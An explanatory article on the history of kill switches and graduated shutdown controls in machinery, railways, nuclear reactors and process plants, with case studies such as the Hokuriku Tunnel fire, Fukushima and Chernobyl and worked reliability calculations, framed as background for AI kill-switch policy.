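# Kill switches for AI systems: the history of the idea and the case for graduated controls

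## Stopping machines by hand: brakes, dead man's controls and the red button, 1850s to today

A kill switch is a control that stops a machine completely and at once, usually through one human action such as pressing a button or pulling a cord. In an accident, the people nearby may not have the time or knowledge to stop the machine in the ordinary way. The term comes from machinery and vehicles, but lawmakers and companies now also use it for controls that would halt an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For AI, it often covers partial controls as well as a complete stop.

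Whether a complete stop is the right response depends on the machine. Engineers call the condition in which a system does least harm its safe state. A lawnmower is in its safe state when it is switched off. Stopping the engine of a car in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, and the car's safe state is standing on the hard shoulder with its lights on. A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after its operators shut it down, so switching it off is not enough to make it safe.

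A fail-safe design brings a system to its safe state after a fault or a loss of power, without anyone acting. In a passenger lift, an electromagnet holds a spring-loaded brake off the drive while current flows. If the current fails, the springs close the brake and hold the cabin in place.

Graduated control means a set of interventions ordered by severity. A driver who hears a strange noise can ease off the accelerator, then brake, then pull over, then switch off the engine. The early steps are reversible, so if the noise turns out to be a bottle rolling under the seat, the driver has lost only a few seconds.

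### Cutting one machine off from the engine

By the 1850s a typical steam-powered mill had one engine driving many machines. The engine turned a long shaft below the ceiling, and leather belts connected pulleys on the shaft to the machines. Stopping the engine stopped every machine, and the engine often stood in another room.

Workers could stop a single machine with two pulleys mounted side by side. The "fast" pulley turned with its shaft, and the "loose" pulley spun freely on it. A lever, known as striking gear or a belt shifter, pushed the running belt sideways from the fast pulley to the loose one. The machine then lost its drive, while the belt and the rest of the mill kept running.

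Legislators began to require emergency stops through factory inspection laws. Massachusetts passed the first factory safety law in the United States in 1877, with rules for guarding belts, shafts and gears. According to a history published by the US Department of Labor, a further law of 1886 let inspectors order the owner of a steam-driven factory to install a bell, a speaking tube or some other link to the engine, so that the engineer could shut off the machinery quickly. An emergency stop therefore depended on the engineer hearing the signal and acting on it. New York's inspectors asked their legislature for the same rule in 1887, and by 1906 Pennsylvania required belt shifters. The Massachusetts requirement was still in force in the state's statutes in 2024, when the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 124* listed "speaking tubes, electric bells or appliances to control the motive power".

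Section 13 of Britain's *Factories Act 1937* required every workroom to have a device that could promptly cut the power to its shafts and belts. It also required striking gear that prevented the belt from creeping back onto the fast pulley and restarting the machine. India's Factories Act of 1948, as reproduced by the Delhi Labour Department, has similar rules. Every workroom must have a device for cutting off power in emergencies, and any such device that could slip from "off" to "on" must have a lock.

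The British Act also let the minister make regulations allowing specified adult men to oil the shafts or shift the belts while they ran, if stopping them would seriously interfere with a continuous process.

### The automatic air brake

Trains were harder to stop, because they carry their own momentum and can break apart. George Westinghouse, an American engineer, patented an air brake in 1869. In its first version, the driver applied the brakes by sending compressed air from a pump on the locomotive through a pipe to a brake cylinder on each carriage. This "straight" air brake had three faults, according to Railway Wonders of the World. It was slow even on a train of moderate length, it braked the front carriages before the rear ones, and it failed completely if the train broke in two, because the air escaped.

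Westinghouse's remedy, which he patented in 1872, reversed the role of the pressure. He gave each carriage its own small tank of compressed air and a device called a triple valve, which connects the pipe, the tank and the brake cylinder. The brake then works as follows:

- To release the brakes, the driver fills the pipe. The pressure pushes the triple valve into a position where air flows from the pipe into the tank and the brake cylinder empties.
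- To apply them, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The tank now holds air at a higher pressure than the pipe, and the difference pushes the valve across. Air flows from the tank into the cylinder and forces the brake blocks against the wheels.
- If a hose bursts or a coupling parts, the pipe loses its air, and the valves on both halves of the train move exactly as they would for the driver.

Every carriage stores the force needed for braking, and air pressure in the pipe holds it back, so a loss of pressure applies the brakes. *The Westinghouse Brake*, an older description republished by HackerNoon, notes that the driver, a guard or even a passenger could apply the brake, and that the failure of a vital part would also apply it.

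The design is graduated as well as fail-safe. The driver can let a little air out of the pipe to brake gently, or empty it for an emergency stop. The brakes depend on air in the tanks, though, so they weaken if the driver brakes repeatedly without giving the tanks time to refill.

### The dead man's handle

The air brake protected against equipment failure. Electric trains brought another danger, because the driver was often alone in the cab and could collapse with the power on.

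A dead man's control stops the machine unless a person, or a signal, keeps confirming that it may run. Garson O'Toole (2011), who researches word and phrase origins, quoted an early printed use of the name in *dead man's switch*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. It came from the *Electrical World and Engineer* of 15 February 1902, six years before the first example of "dead man's handle" that the *Oxford English Dictionary* had in 2011. The 1902 article described a patent issued to W. B. Potter on 28 January that year. The driver had to keep a hand on the controller whenever the motors were drawing power, and "should he drop dead or become disabled, the train will stop of itself". An engineering journal of 1905–06, which O'Toole also quoted, explained that when the driver let go, a spring returned the handle to the off position and this opened all the switches.

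A dead man's control stops the machine when the operator releases it, so unlike a kill switch, it doesn't depend on somebody acting in an emergency. But a heavy object or a slumped body can hold the control down, so many railways added vigilance devices, which apply the brakes unless the driver also presses a button or moves a control at intervals.

"Kill switch" appears to be the newer phrase. Dictionary.com dates its first recorded use to 1950–60 but gives no quotation. By then, belt shifters and automatic brakes had been in use for generations. The dictionary also lists a more recent sense, a remote command that locks, disables or wipes a lost or stolen device.

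### The emergency stop

The standardised kill switch on machinery is the emergency stop, usually a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The International Organization for Standardization set out its design principles in ISO 13850, first published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996) and revised in 2006 and 2015. The standard applies whether electricity, compressed air or hydraulic fluid drives the machine.

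Four features distinguish an emergency stop from an ordinary off button. Mark Eitzman, a machine safety manager interviewed for Control Design's *What is an emergency stop* (2023), described most of them:

- A single manual action triggers the stop. Pressing a button or pulling a cable will do, and the operator has no menu to open and nothing to confirm.
- The stop command has priority, and no other control function may override it.
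- The device latches, so it stays in the stop position after the operator lets go.
- Resetting and restarting are separate acts. A person must first release the device by hand, for instance by twisting it, and then give a deliberate command to start.

The separation in the last item protects anyone who has reached into the machine after it stopped. Joseph Torzillo explained in an article on choosing emergency stops, published in the trade magazine *Machine Design*, that if several buttons have been pressed, someone must release every one before the machine can run again. He also described how the button can fail. Closed electrical contacts inside it let power flow, and pressing the button forces them apart. If vibration or poor installation separates the button from its contact block, the button can look normal but do nothing when pressed. Manufacturers responded with one-piece switches,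 and with contact blocks that shut the machine down if the two parts separate.

Eitzman told Control Design that every activation, even a test, puts mechanical, electrical or hydraulic stress on the equipment. The owner therefore has to weigh wear against confidence that the stop works, Eitzman said, and should test more often where the risk is greater.

Another trade-off is between preventing accidental presses and keeping the button quick to reach. On construction machinery, manufacturers sometimes fit a collar around the button to prevent such presses. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), which gives guidance on European machinery law, accepts collars only where the button remains quickly accessible, and treats a full collar as unacceptable in principle unless tests show it to be suitable. It rejects outright a "flap stop", a hinged cover with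 a red button on it that presses an ordinary stop switch underneath, because a user can leave the flap open and the red button then can't press the switch.

#### What the button does not cover

ISO 13850 excludes hand-held and hand-guided machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. BSI, the British standards body, introduces the standard with the sentence "There should always be an emergency stop button on machinery for safety", and then lists these exclusions in a note. European law exempts a machine from needing an emergency stop if the device would not shorten the stopping time, or would not help anyone take the special measures that the danger calls for. If the normal control already stops a machine as fast as possible, a second button doesn't help, but it leads people to believe that it will.

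The same caution explains why an emergency stop never replaces guards. Someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, and a press can close on a hand well before that. A fence keeps the hand out, and a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, stops the machine when a hand interrupts the beams. The European Commission classes light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners as protective devices, and in its guidance describes the emergency stop as an addition to them.

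Designers also choose whether the button stops part of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines. In the chip industry, the SEMI S2-93 guidelines distinguish an emergency-off switch from an emergency stop. Torzillo noted that this emergency stop should halt all hazardous motion where people interact with the equipment, while leaving associated equipment running.

### Three ways to stop

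The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The differences are easiest to see on a heavy spinning drum, for example one with a moment of inertia of 50 kg·m² turning at 600 revolutions a minute, or about 63 radians a second. Friction in the bearings resists the drum with a torque of 10 newton-metres. Its stopping time is the moment of inertia multiplied by the speed in radians per second, divided by the resisting torque.

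| Category | Power to the motor | Effect on the drum | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Coasts for about 314 seconds | Yes |
| 1 | Stays on for braking, then cut | With 300 newton-metres of motor braking, stops in about 10 seconds | Yes |
| 2 | Stays on for braking and afterwards | Stops in about 10 seconds, with the motor still live | No |

Cutting the power at once leaves a dangerous drum turning for more than five minutes, so category 1 is the safe choice here. Control Design also recommends category 1 for loads with high inertia. It recommends the same for loads that could topple, because the motor can slow them gradually instead of jerking them to a halt.

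Category 1 has a weakness too, because the motor cannot brake the drum during a power cut. A designer can solve this by adding a brake that springs apply and electricity holds off, which works on the same principle as Westinghouse's. If the spring brake is strong enough, category 0 is also safe for the drum. The category describes only how the power is handled, so whether a stop is safe depends on the rest of the machine.

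A category 2 stop is useful when a robot arm is holding a heavy part. If the gripper is an electromagnet, cutting its power drops the part. A category 2 stop halts the arm but keeps the motors and the magnet on, so the robot can hold its position and resume from there. This suits a pause in production but not an emergency, because a fault in the controls could still set a powered arm moving. The designer has to make the emergency stop safe by other means, such as spring brakes on the joints and a gripper that stays closed without power.

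### Slowing down instead of stopping

Partial controls reduce the danger while the machine keeps working. One is safely limited speed, a function in the motor's drive that monitors the motor's speed and triggers a stop if it exceeds a set limit. This lets a technician watch or adjust a moving machine that would be too dangerous at full speed. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, limits a robot to 250 millimetres a second when a technician controls it manually in reduced-speed mode.

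The current edition of ISO 10218, from 2025, also took in rules for robots working beside people, which ISO had published separately in 2016. Under one of them, speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between robot and person, and the robot must slow or stop before that distance becomes too short. The minimum is the sum of:

- the distance the person could walk while the robot reacts and comes to rest, usually calculated at 1.6 metres a second;
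- the distance the robot travels before it begins to brake;
- the distance it travels while braking;
- allowances for reaching arms and for measurement errors.

A robot moving at 1 metre a second might react in 0.1 seconds and need another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. In that half-second the person could cover 0.8 metres and the robot 0.3 metres, so they must stay at least 1.1 metres apart, plus the allowances. If the robot moves at 0.25 metres a second and brakes in 0.1 seconds, the figure falls to about 0.36 metres. Slowing the robot lets the person come closer without stopping the work, and if the person comes closer still, the robot stops.

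All of this depends on sensors that detect people reliably and on known stopping times. Machines with graduated controls keep the red button partly because it requires neither.

### The Hokuriku Tunnel fire

Machine designers can test in advance whether stopping a machine leaves it in a safe state. The operating manual of Japanese National Railways told drivers to stop at once if fire broke out on a train, wherever the train was, but this rule was wrong for long tunnels.

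On 6 December 1969 a fire started in the generator car of the *Nihonkai*, a sleeper express with about 500 people on board, inside the 13.87-kilometre Hokuriku Tunnel. The driver kept going, judging that stopping in the tunnel would hamper evacuation and firefighting. Hisamune and Nakayama (2015), in *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire from Hokuriku-Tunnel*, reconstructed the events from newspapers of the time. The crew found the fire at 6:18 and moved passengers from the nearest carriages towards the rear. At about 6:25 the driver stopped 300 metres beyond the exit. Firefighters put out the fire by around 7:00, and nobody was hurt. The railway disciplined the driver for breaking its rule on stopping.

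Three years later, on 6 November 1972, fire broke out in the dining car of the *Kitaguni*, a night express from Osaka to Aomori carrying about 760 people. Passengers raised the alarm at about 1:10 a.m. At 1:13 the driver stopped the train, as the manual required, 5.3 kilometres into the same tunnel. Hisamune and Nakayama list the earlier punishment among the reasons he followed the rule.

The crew failed to put out the fire and began to uncouple the burning car. They freed the carriages behind it, but smoke and flames kept them from separating those in front. They then decided to drive the front part out of the tunnel after all. At 1:52 the power failed. The driver telephoned the controllers to ask them to restore it, but they refused because they feared electrocuting people on the track, so the train could no longer move.

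About 50 minutes after the train stopped, passengers in the rear carriages were ordered to leave it, and all of them got out. The order did not reach everyone in front. About 250 people escaped because the driver of an oncoming express found them on the line, took them aboard and reversed out of the tunnel. Thirty people died and 714 were injured. Masayuki Nakao writes in *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* that the dead were 29 passengers and one crew member, and that carbon monoxide poisoning killed them. He lists the manual's stop rule among the causes of the disaster, along with flammable carriages, poor ventilation and radios that did not work in the tunnel.

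Hisamune and Nakayama estimate that if the *Kitaguni* had kept moving, it could have left the tunnel in five to ten minutes and far fewer people would have died. The earlier fire, on the *Nihonkai*, was in a car without passengers, and that train had four or five kilometres to go, while the *Kitaguni* had more than eight. But a train normally passed through the whole tunnel in about ten minutes, so the estimate is plausible. After its own investigation, the railway reached the same view. It replaced the instruction to stop on the spot in all circumstances with one to leave the tunnel first if the train could still run, and it withdrew the punishment of the 1969 driver.

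The new rule covered trains that could still move. In May 2011 an express on Hokkaido's Sekisho Line caught fire, made an emergency stop in a tunnel and burned out. The passengers survived because they left the train on their own initiative, and the transport ministry ordered the operator, JR Hokkaido, to improve its procedures. By then, as Mass Transit reported in *Sapporo*, all of Japan's railway companies told drivers to avoid stopping in tunnels, but they had no clear instructions for a train that had already stopped in one.

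## Reactors and process plants: when shutting down is itself dangerous, 1942 to 2011

### Chicago Pile-1 and the word "scram"

On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. It was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside. When a uranium atom splits, it gives off neutrons, which can split more uranium atoms and keep a chain reaction going. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so pushing a cadmium-plated rod into the pile slowed the reaction, and pulling it out let the reaction grow.

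Nobody had run a reactor before, and Fermi's team did not rely on a single method of stopping it. Corbin Allardice and Edward Trapnell based their 1946 account on interviews with more than a dozen of the scientists present. The account, reprinted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), describes four controls:

- George Weil stood on the floor of the court and moved the main control rod by hand.
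- An electrically operated rod went in automatically if the neutron count passed a set level.
- A heavy weight on a rope could drag an emergency rod called "Zip" into the pile. A second rope, tied to the balcony rail, held Zip out, and Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut it with an axe.
- Three men on a platform above the pile could flood it with a solution of cadmium salt.

The axe was there in case the automatic rod failed or, according to a U.S. Department of Energy history of the Manhattan Project, in case Weil became incapacitated. The liquid, the last resort, would have soaked the graphite with a neutron absorber and probably ruined the pile, whereas the team could pull any of the rods out again and continue.

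The pile also had a spurious trip, a shutdown triggered when there was no danger. Late in the morning, as the neutron count climbed, the automatic rod slammed in because the team had set its trip level too low. Fermi sent everyone to lunch, and in the afternoon they reset the rod and tried again. This time the reaction became self-sustaining and ran for 28 minutes, until Walter Zinn put Zip back in at 3:53 p.m.

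Engineers call the sudden shutdown of a reactor a scram. According to a popular story, Fermi coined the word that day as an acronym for Hilberry's job, "Safety Control Rod Axe Man". Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* repeats a version of it, and in 2000 Oak Ridge National Laboratory's newsletter printed a second-hand account from a man whose colleague had worked on the pile.

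Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found the story doubtful when he examined it in the NRC's *Putting the Axe to the 'Scram' Myth*. Hilberry heard it only years later, from someone else. Leona Marshall Libby, who was present, wrote in her memoir that a colleague, Volney Wilson, called the safety rods "scram rods". Warren Nyer, one of the men with the cadmium solution, told Wellock that Wilson had been assembling an electrical panel with a big red button. Someone asked what to do after pressing the button, and Wilson answered, "You scram out of here." In a 1951 technical report, Fermi also called a shutdown circuit designed by Wilson's team the "SCRAM line".

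Nyer was recalling a conversation from decades earlier, but Fermi's report supports his account. There was certainly an axe, and Argonne quotes Hilberry as saying he "felt silly as hell" holding it.

### Decay heat

Chicago Pile-1 ran at such low power that it needed no cooling. A power station's reactor needs cooling even after a scram. The control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep giving off heat as they decay, and no control can stop this.

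Engineers estimate it with a formula known as the Way-Wigner approximation:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat, P₀ the reactor's power before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The formula rests on the rule of thumb that the heat from a batch of fragments is roughly proportional to the batch's age raised to the power −1.2. At time t after shutdown, the youngest fragments are t seconds old and the oldest are t + T. Adding up the heat from fragments of every age in that range gives the two terms in the brackets. A longer run leaves more fragments, which the formula reflects through a smaller second term and a larger total.

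For a reactor that has run for a year, T is about 31.6 million seconds. The table applies the formula to one whose full power is 3,000 megawatts of heat, which is typical of a large power station.

| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 181 megawatts |
| 1 minute | 2.5% | 76 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 megawatts |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 megawatts |
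| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 megawatts |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 megawatts |

The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) makes the same point about a plant of this size, noting that 1% of full power is still 30 million watts. That is enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second once the water is at boiling point. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel is eventually left dry and melts.

The formula is only a rough guide. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, this type of formula is likely to overestimate the heat, but by no more than a factor of two. Argonne also questions the formula's name, because neither of the papers usually cited as its source appears to contain it. A handbook text in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives higher figures: about 7% immediately after shutdown, 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. By either set of figures,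 a large reactor needs cooling for weeks after it stops.

### Fukushima: the shutdown worked and the fuel melted

On 11 March 2011, at 14:46, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the east coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station were running at full power. Sensors detected the shaking and triggered a scram, or emergency shutdown. The *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the station's operator, reports that all the control rods went into all three reactors, and a Government of Japan report times the scram of Unit 3 at 14:47. Stored pressure drives the rods into reactors of this type, so the shutdown did not depend on outside electricity.

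At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the cooling failed. The 2015 assessment of the accident by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists three things operators must do to keep a reactor safe: control the chain reaction, remove heat from the fuel and confine the radioactive material. All six units had the chain reaction under control. The earthquake, however, had cut every power line into the station. Emergency diesel generators started automatically, and the plant worked as designed for the next 50 minutes.

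During that time the operators of Unit 1 had to slow the reactor's cooling. The unit had two isolation condensers, which pass steam from the reactor through tubes submerged in a tank of water and return the condensed water by gravity. Both started automatically and cooled the reactor so fast that the operators, following their procedures, stopped them to protect the steel reactor vessel from thermal stress. They then used only one condenser, to keep the rate of cooling within the prescribed range.

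The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawalls, built for waves of up to 5.5 metres, held it back. About ten minutes later a second wave reached 14 to 15 metres. It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore and flooded the buildings, and the station lost its diesel generators and much of its battery power. By the formula above, a reactor that had run for a year would still have been producing heat at about 1.1% of its full power.

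The operators had lost most of their instruments as well as their pumps. Fire engines and other low-pressure pumps can push water into a reactor only after operators lower the pressure inside it, and the IAEA found that delays in doing so contributed to the loss of cooling. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted. Hydrogen escaped and exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4, and radioactive material leaked into the air and the sea. TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* attributes the accident to the failure to cool the reactors.

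According to TEPCO's explanation, the operators were trying to reach cold shutdown, a safe state in which the water in the reactor is below 100°C. Reaching it requires people to inject water, lower the pressure and carry heat away. The scram was fail-safe, but it took the reactors only part of the way to a safe state, and the rest required working equipment. The earthquake and tsunami also affected the four other nuclear power stations along the coast to varying degrees, but their operators shut down all the running reactors safely.

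### Chernobyl: the shutdown raised the power

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the shutdown itself was dangerous. On 26 April 1986 an operator of Unit 4 pressed AZ-5, the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an IAEA advisory group, is the most thorough official explanation of the disaster and revises the group's 1986 report. It centers on two features of the Soviet RBMK reactor. Graphite in the reactor slows the neutrons and keeps the chain reaction going, while the cooling water absorbs some of them. Replacing water with steam can therefore speed up the reaction. The IAEA calls this a positive void coefficient, where a "void" is a steam bubble.

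The other feature was the design of the control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When the operators raised a rod, the displacer filled the space it left and kept out water, which would have absorbed neutrons and wasted fuel. When a rod was fully raised, its displacer hung in the middle of the seven-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

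That night the staff were running the reactor at low power for a test of one of its turbines. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the fuel. To keep the reactor running despite the xenon, the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods. The sequence after that was as follows:

1. At 1:23:40 a.m., according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the operator pressed the button on the foreman's instructions, and the rods began to descend from the top of the core.
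2. The displacers moved down and pushed the water out of the bottom of the rod channels. Graphite now stood where water had been absorbing neutrons, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up.
3. The absorbing parts of the rods entered the top of the core at the same time. This did little for the bottom, because the core was so large, and its middle so full of xenon, that the upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors.
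4. The extra power boiled more of the cooling water. The steam absorbed fewer neutrons than the water had, and the power rose further.
5. At 1:23:43 the alarms for excessive power came on. The operating log then records severe shocks and states that the rods stopped before they reached the bottom.

The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in because the water in their narrow channels resisted them. At that average speed, about 0.4 metres a second, the displacers would have needed about three seconds to push out the lowest 1.25 metres of water. During that time the rods were adding to the reaction at the bottom of the core, while their absorbing parts were still far above it.

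This "positive scram" effect depended on the state of the reactor. If enough rods are already partly inserted, their absorbing tips sit in the active part of the core and begin to reduce the power as soon as they move. The rules at Chernobyl required a minimum equivalent to 15 inserted rods, and the operators had gone below it. But the IAEA concluded that they thought the limit was for keeping the power evenly spread, and that they probably did not know the actual figure during the test. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documents contained no warning that the protection system would do the opposite of its job when few rods were inserted. Dyatlov had his own conduct to defend, but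 the IAEA's account of what the operators understood matches his.

The designers had less excuse, because staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the effect in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and promised design changes, but he made none, and the plants did not adopt the new procedures he recommended. People apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

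The IAEA judged that the scram may well have been decisive, but noted that a fault in the cooling pumps or a burst fuel channel could have set off much the same accident, given how strongly the reactor responded to steam. The staff had also blocked an automatic trip that would have scrammed the reactor when the turbine stopped. The IAEA's 1986 report had stated that this trip "would have saved the reactor", but the agency withdrew that judgement after learning about the rods, because an automatic scram would have inserted the same rods into the same core.

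### Safety instrumented systems

Oil refineries and chemical plants also rely on automatic shutdown systems, called safety instrumented systems. Each has sensors, a "logic solver" (a relay circuit or a computer) and final elements, usually valves, that carry out the solver's commands. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes these systems as an established form of the kill switch that lawmakers now want for AI.

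*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipe that can withstand 139 bar feeding equipment that can withstand only 48 bar. If two of the three pressure sensors read 48 bar, a logic solver closes two valves in series, either of which can stop the flow alone. Ye calls this chain a safety instrumented function, and a plant may have hundreds of them.

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission govern such systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. Both grade each safety function by its probability of failing when needed. At safety integrity level 1, that probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the range is 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 at level 2 and 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 at level 3.

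The reliability engineers Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that a shutdown system can fail by doing nothing when the plant is in danger or by stopping the plant when nothing is wrong. IEC 61511 requires designers to address both failures and to set a maximum rate of spurious trips for every function. Ye writes that engineers often neglect this limit, partly because the standard supplies no formula for it.

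### The arithmetic of voting

Designers can reduce either kind of failure by installing several sensors and choosing how many must agree before the system acts. Engineers write "one out of two" if either of two sensors can trip the system, and "two out of three" if any two of three must agree.

Suppose a pressure sensor develops a dangerous hidden fault, such as a reading stuck at normal, at a rate λ of one in a million hours. Technicians test it once a year, so T is 8,760 hours and λT is 0.00876. Ye's general formulas then give the following results:

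- **One sensor.** A fault can arise at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The probability that the sensor is dead when needed is λT/2, or 1 in 228.
- **One out of two.** Both sensors must have failed. The probability of this is (λt)² at time t after the test, and its average over the year is (λT)²/3, or about 1 in 39,000.
- **Two out of three.** The system fails if any two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is three times as high: (λT)², or about 1 in 13,000.
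- **Two out of two.** Either fault disables the system, so the probability is twice that of one sensor: λT, or 1 in 114.

These results hold only if the sensors fail independently. In practice, frost, dirt or a badly written test procedure can disable them all at once. Engineers allow for this by treating a fraction of all faults as shared. If the fraction is 10%, the shared faults alone disable the system with probability 0.1 × λT/2, or 1 in 2,280, which far outweighs the gain from having more sensors.

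Suppose each sensor also gives a false alarm once in 100,000 hours and takes 24 hours to repair. In a one-out-of-two system, either sensor can stop the plant, so false trips are twice as frequent as with one sensor. In a two-out-of-three system, a false trip requires a second sensor to give a false alarm while the first is being repaired. That would happen about once in 7,900 years if the sensors were independent, but shared faults reduce the interval to about 113 years.

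| Sensors needed for a trip | Chance of not acting when needed | Same, with 10% of faults shared | Average time between false trips, with 10% of faults shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 1 in 228 | 1 in 228 | 11 years |
| One out of two | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 6 years |
| Two out of two | 1 in 114 | 1 in 114 | 114 years |
| Two out of three | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 113 years |

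The calculation leaves out the logic solver and the valves, which can also fail. It assumes that the sensors are identical, that the yearly test finds every hidden fault, and that repairs after the test take no time. The rate of false signals, the repair time and the 10% are illustrative.

Even so, the table shows why two out of three is so common. It is nearly as reliable as one out of two once shared faults are counted, and it trips falsely about one-twentieth as often. In a large plant with 100 such functions, single sensors would cause about nine false trips a year, one out of two about 18, and two out of three fewer than one.

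By Lundteigen and Rausand's general rule, a system that needs k out of n sensors to agree can tolerate n − k sensors that fail to respond and k − 1 that give false signals. Those two numbers add up to n − 1, so with a fixed number of sensors, a designer who guards better against one kind of failure is more exposed to the other. Tolerating one more failure of each kind takes two extra sensors, as in the step from one sensor to two out of three.

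### What a false trip costs

The IEC 61508 standard counts a false trip as a "safe failure" because it leaves the equipment in its safe state. OREDA, a project that collects reliability data on offshore equipment, classes the same event as critical because it interrupts production.

False trips most obviously result in lost production, but they can also make a plant more dangerous. In *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) point to stress on components and to hazards during the restart. During startup, a plant goes through temperatures, pressures and flows that do not occur in steady running, and people do more of the work by hand. On 23 March 2005, an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery while operators were restarting a unit. They had stopped the unit for maintenance, not because of a false trip,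 but false trips force operators to carry out restarts that they would otherwise have avoided.

Ye adds that operators have to investigate every trip and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Ye also says that if a function trips too often, operators stop trusting it and may bypass it, temporarily or permanently, leaving the plant without protection when the danger is real. At Chernobyl, operators could disable certain automatic trips simply by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and their procedures allowed this in some circumstances.

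Sometimes a safety system creates danger when it trips. Lundteigen and Rausand's slides give the example of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. Another is a valve that closes on the outlet of a separator, the vessel in which an oil platform separates oil, gas and water. Fluid keeps arriving and has nowhere to go.

These works are based on how plants operate, not on accident counts, so they provide strong evidence of how a false trip can do harm but weaker evidence of how often it does. The case against false trips doesn't justify leaving a plant without automatic shutdown.

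False trips can come from the surroundings as well as from broken sensors. A flame detector can mistake reflected sunlight for a fire, or correctly detect a flame that is only a welder's. Fail-safe design also causes false trips. According to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, engineers usually design a shutdown system to stop the process if a component fails or the power is lost, so it stops the process more often than necessary. Designers can make false stops less likely by voting, which requires several sensors to agree, or they can limit the extent of the stop so that a mistake does less harm.

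### Shutdown levels on offshore platforms

Offshore oil and gas platforms combine both methods. A platform has fuel under pressure, hot machinery and sleeping quarters on one structure, and the people on board can't walk away from a fire. They also depend on the platform's electricity for light, alarms and firefighting. Shutting everything down at the first sign of trouble would put them in danger, so designers divide shutdowns into levels.

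*Types of Safety Shutdown System*, a post on a forum for instrumentation engineers, lists three levels of shutdown: process, emergency and abandon-platform. Under the rule it gives, a shutdown at one level also triggers every level below it but never one above it. A fault in one pump therefore can't black out the platform, and an operator who starts a high-level shutdown doesn't have to remember to start the lower ones.

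The details differ between platforms, and many split the middle level in two. A typical arrangement is:

| Level | What starts it | What stops | What stays powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process shutdown, one unit | Pressure, liquid level or temperature outside its limits in that unit | The unit, which valves cut off from its neighbours | Everything else, including the rest of production |
| Process shutdown, all units | A fault that affects the whole process, such as the loss of compressed air for the valves | All oil and gas processing | Main generators and living quarters |
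| Emergency shutdown, lower level | A fire or gas leak detected in the process area, or a manual button | Processing and flow from the wells, plus electrical equipment that could ignite gas in the area; the system may also release gas to the flare | Main generators, fire pumps, alarms and lighting |
| Emergency shutdown, upper level | Gas detected where there should be none, such as near the living quarters, or a manual button | The main generators as well | Emergency generator, fire pumps, alarms, communications and emergency lighting |
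| Abandon-platform shutdown | A manual button, once the person in charge has decided to evacuate | Nearly everything that remains | Battery-powered emergency lighting, alarms, communications and navigation lights |

The process shutdowns are the easiest to reverse. After a single unit trips, operators can correct the fault and restart the unit while the rest of the platform keeps running. Each further level disables more of the platform, so it needs stronger evidence of danger. The supplier Kongsberg Maritime says in *Oil and gas Emergency ShutDown system* that designers record which signal triggers which action in cause-and-effect charts. It lists escaping oil or gas, fire and uncontrolled flooding as the typical emergencies.

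In Norway, the emergency level must comply with *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system*, a regulation published by Havtil, the country's offshore safety authority. The system must be fail-safe, work independently of the platform's other systems, and have a simple and clear command structure. Workers must be able to trigger it by hand from stations at strategic points around the platform. The control room must also have a manual way to bypass all the programmable parts and bring the platform to a safe condition, so that a software fault can't prevent it.

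For details, Havtil's guidance refers designers to the international standard ISO 13702 and to Standards Norway's industry standard *NORSOK S-001:2020* (2020), which covers the safety design of offshore installations.

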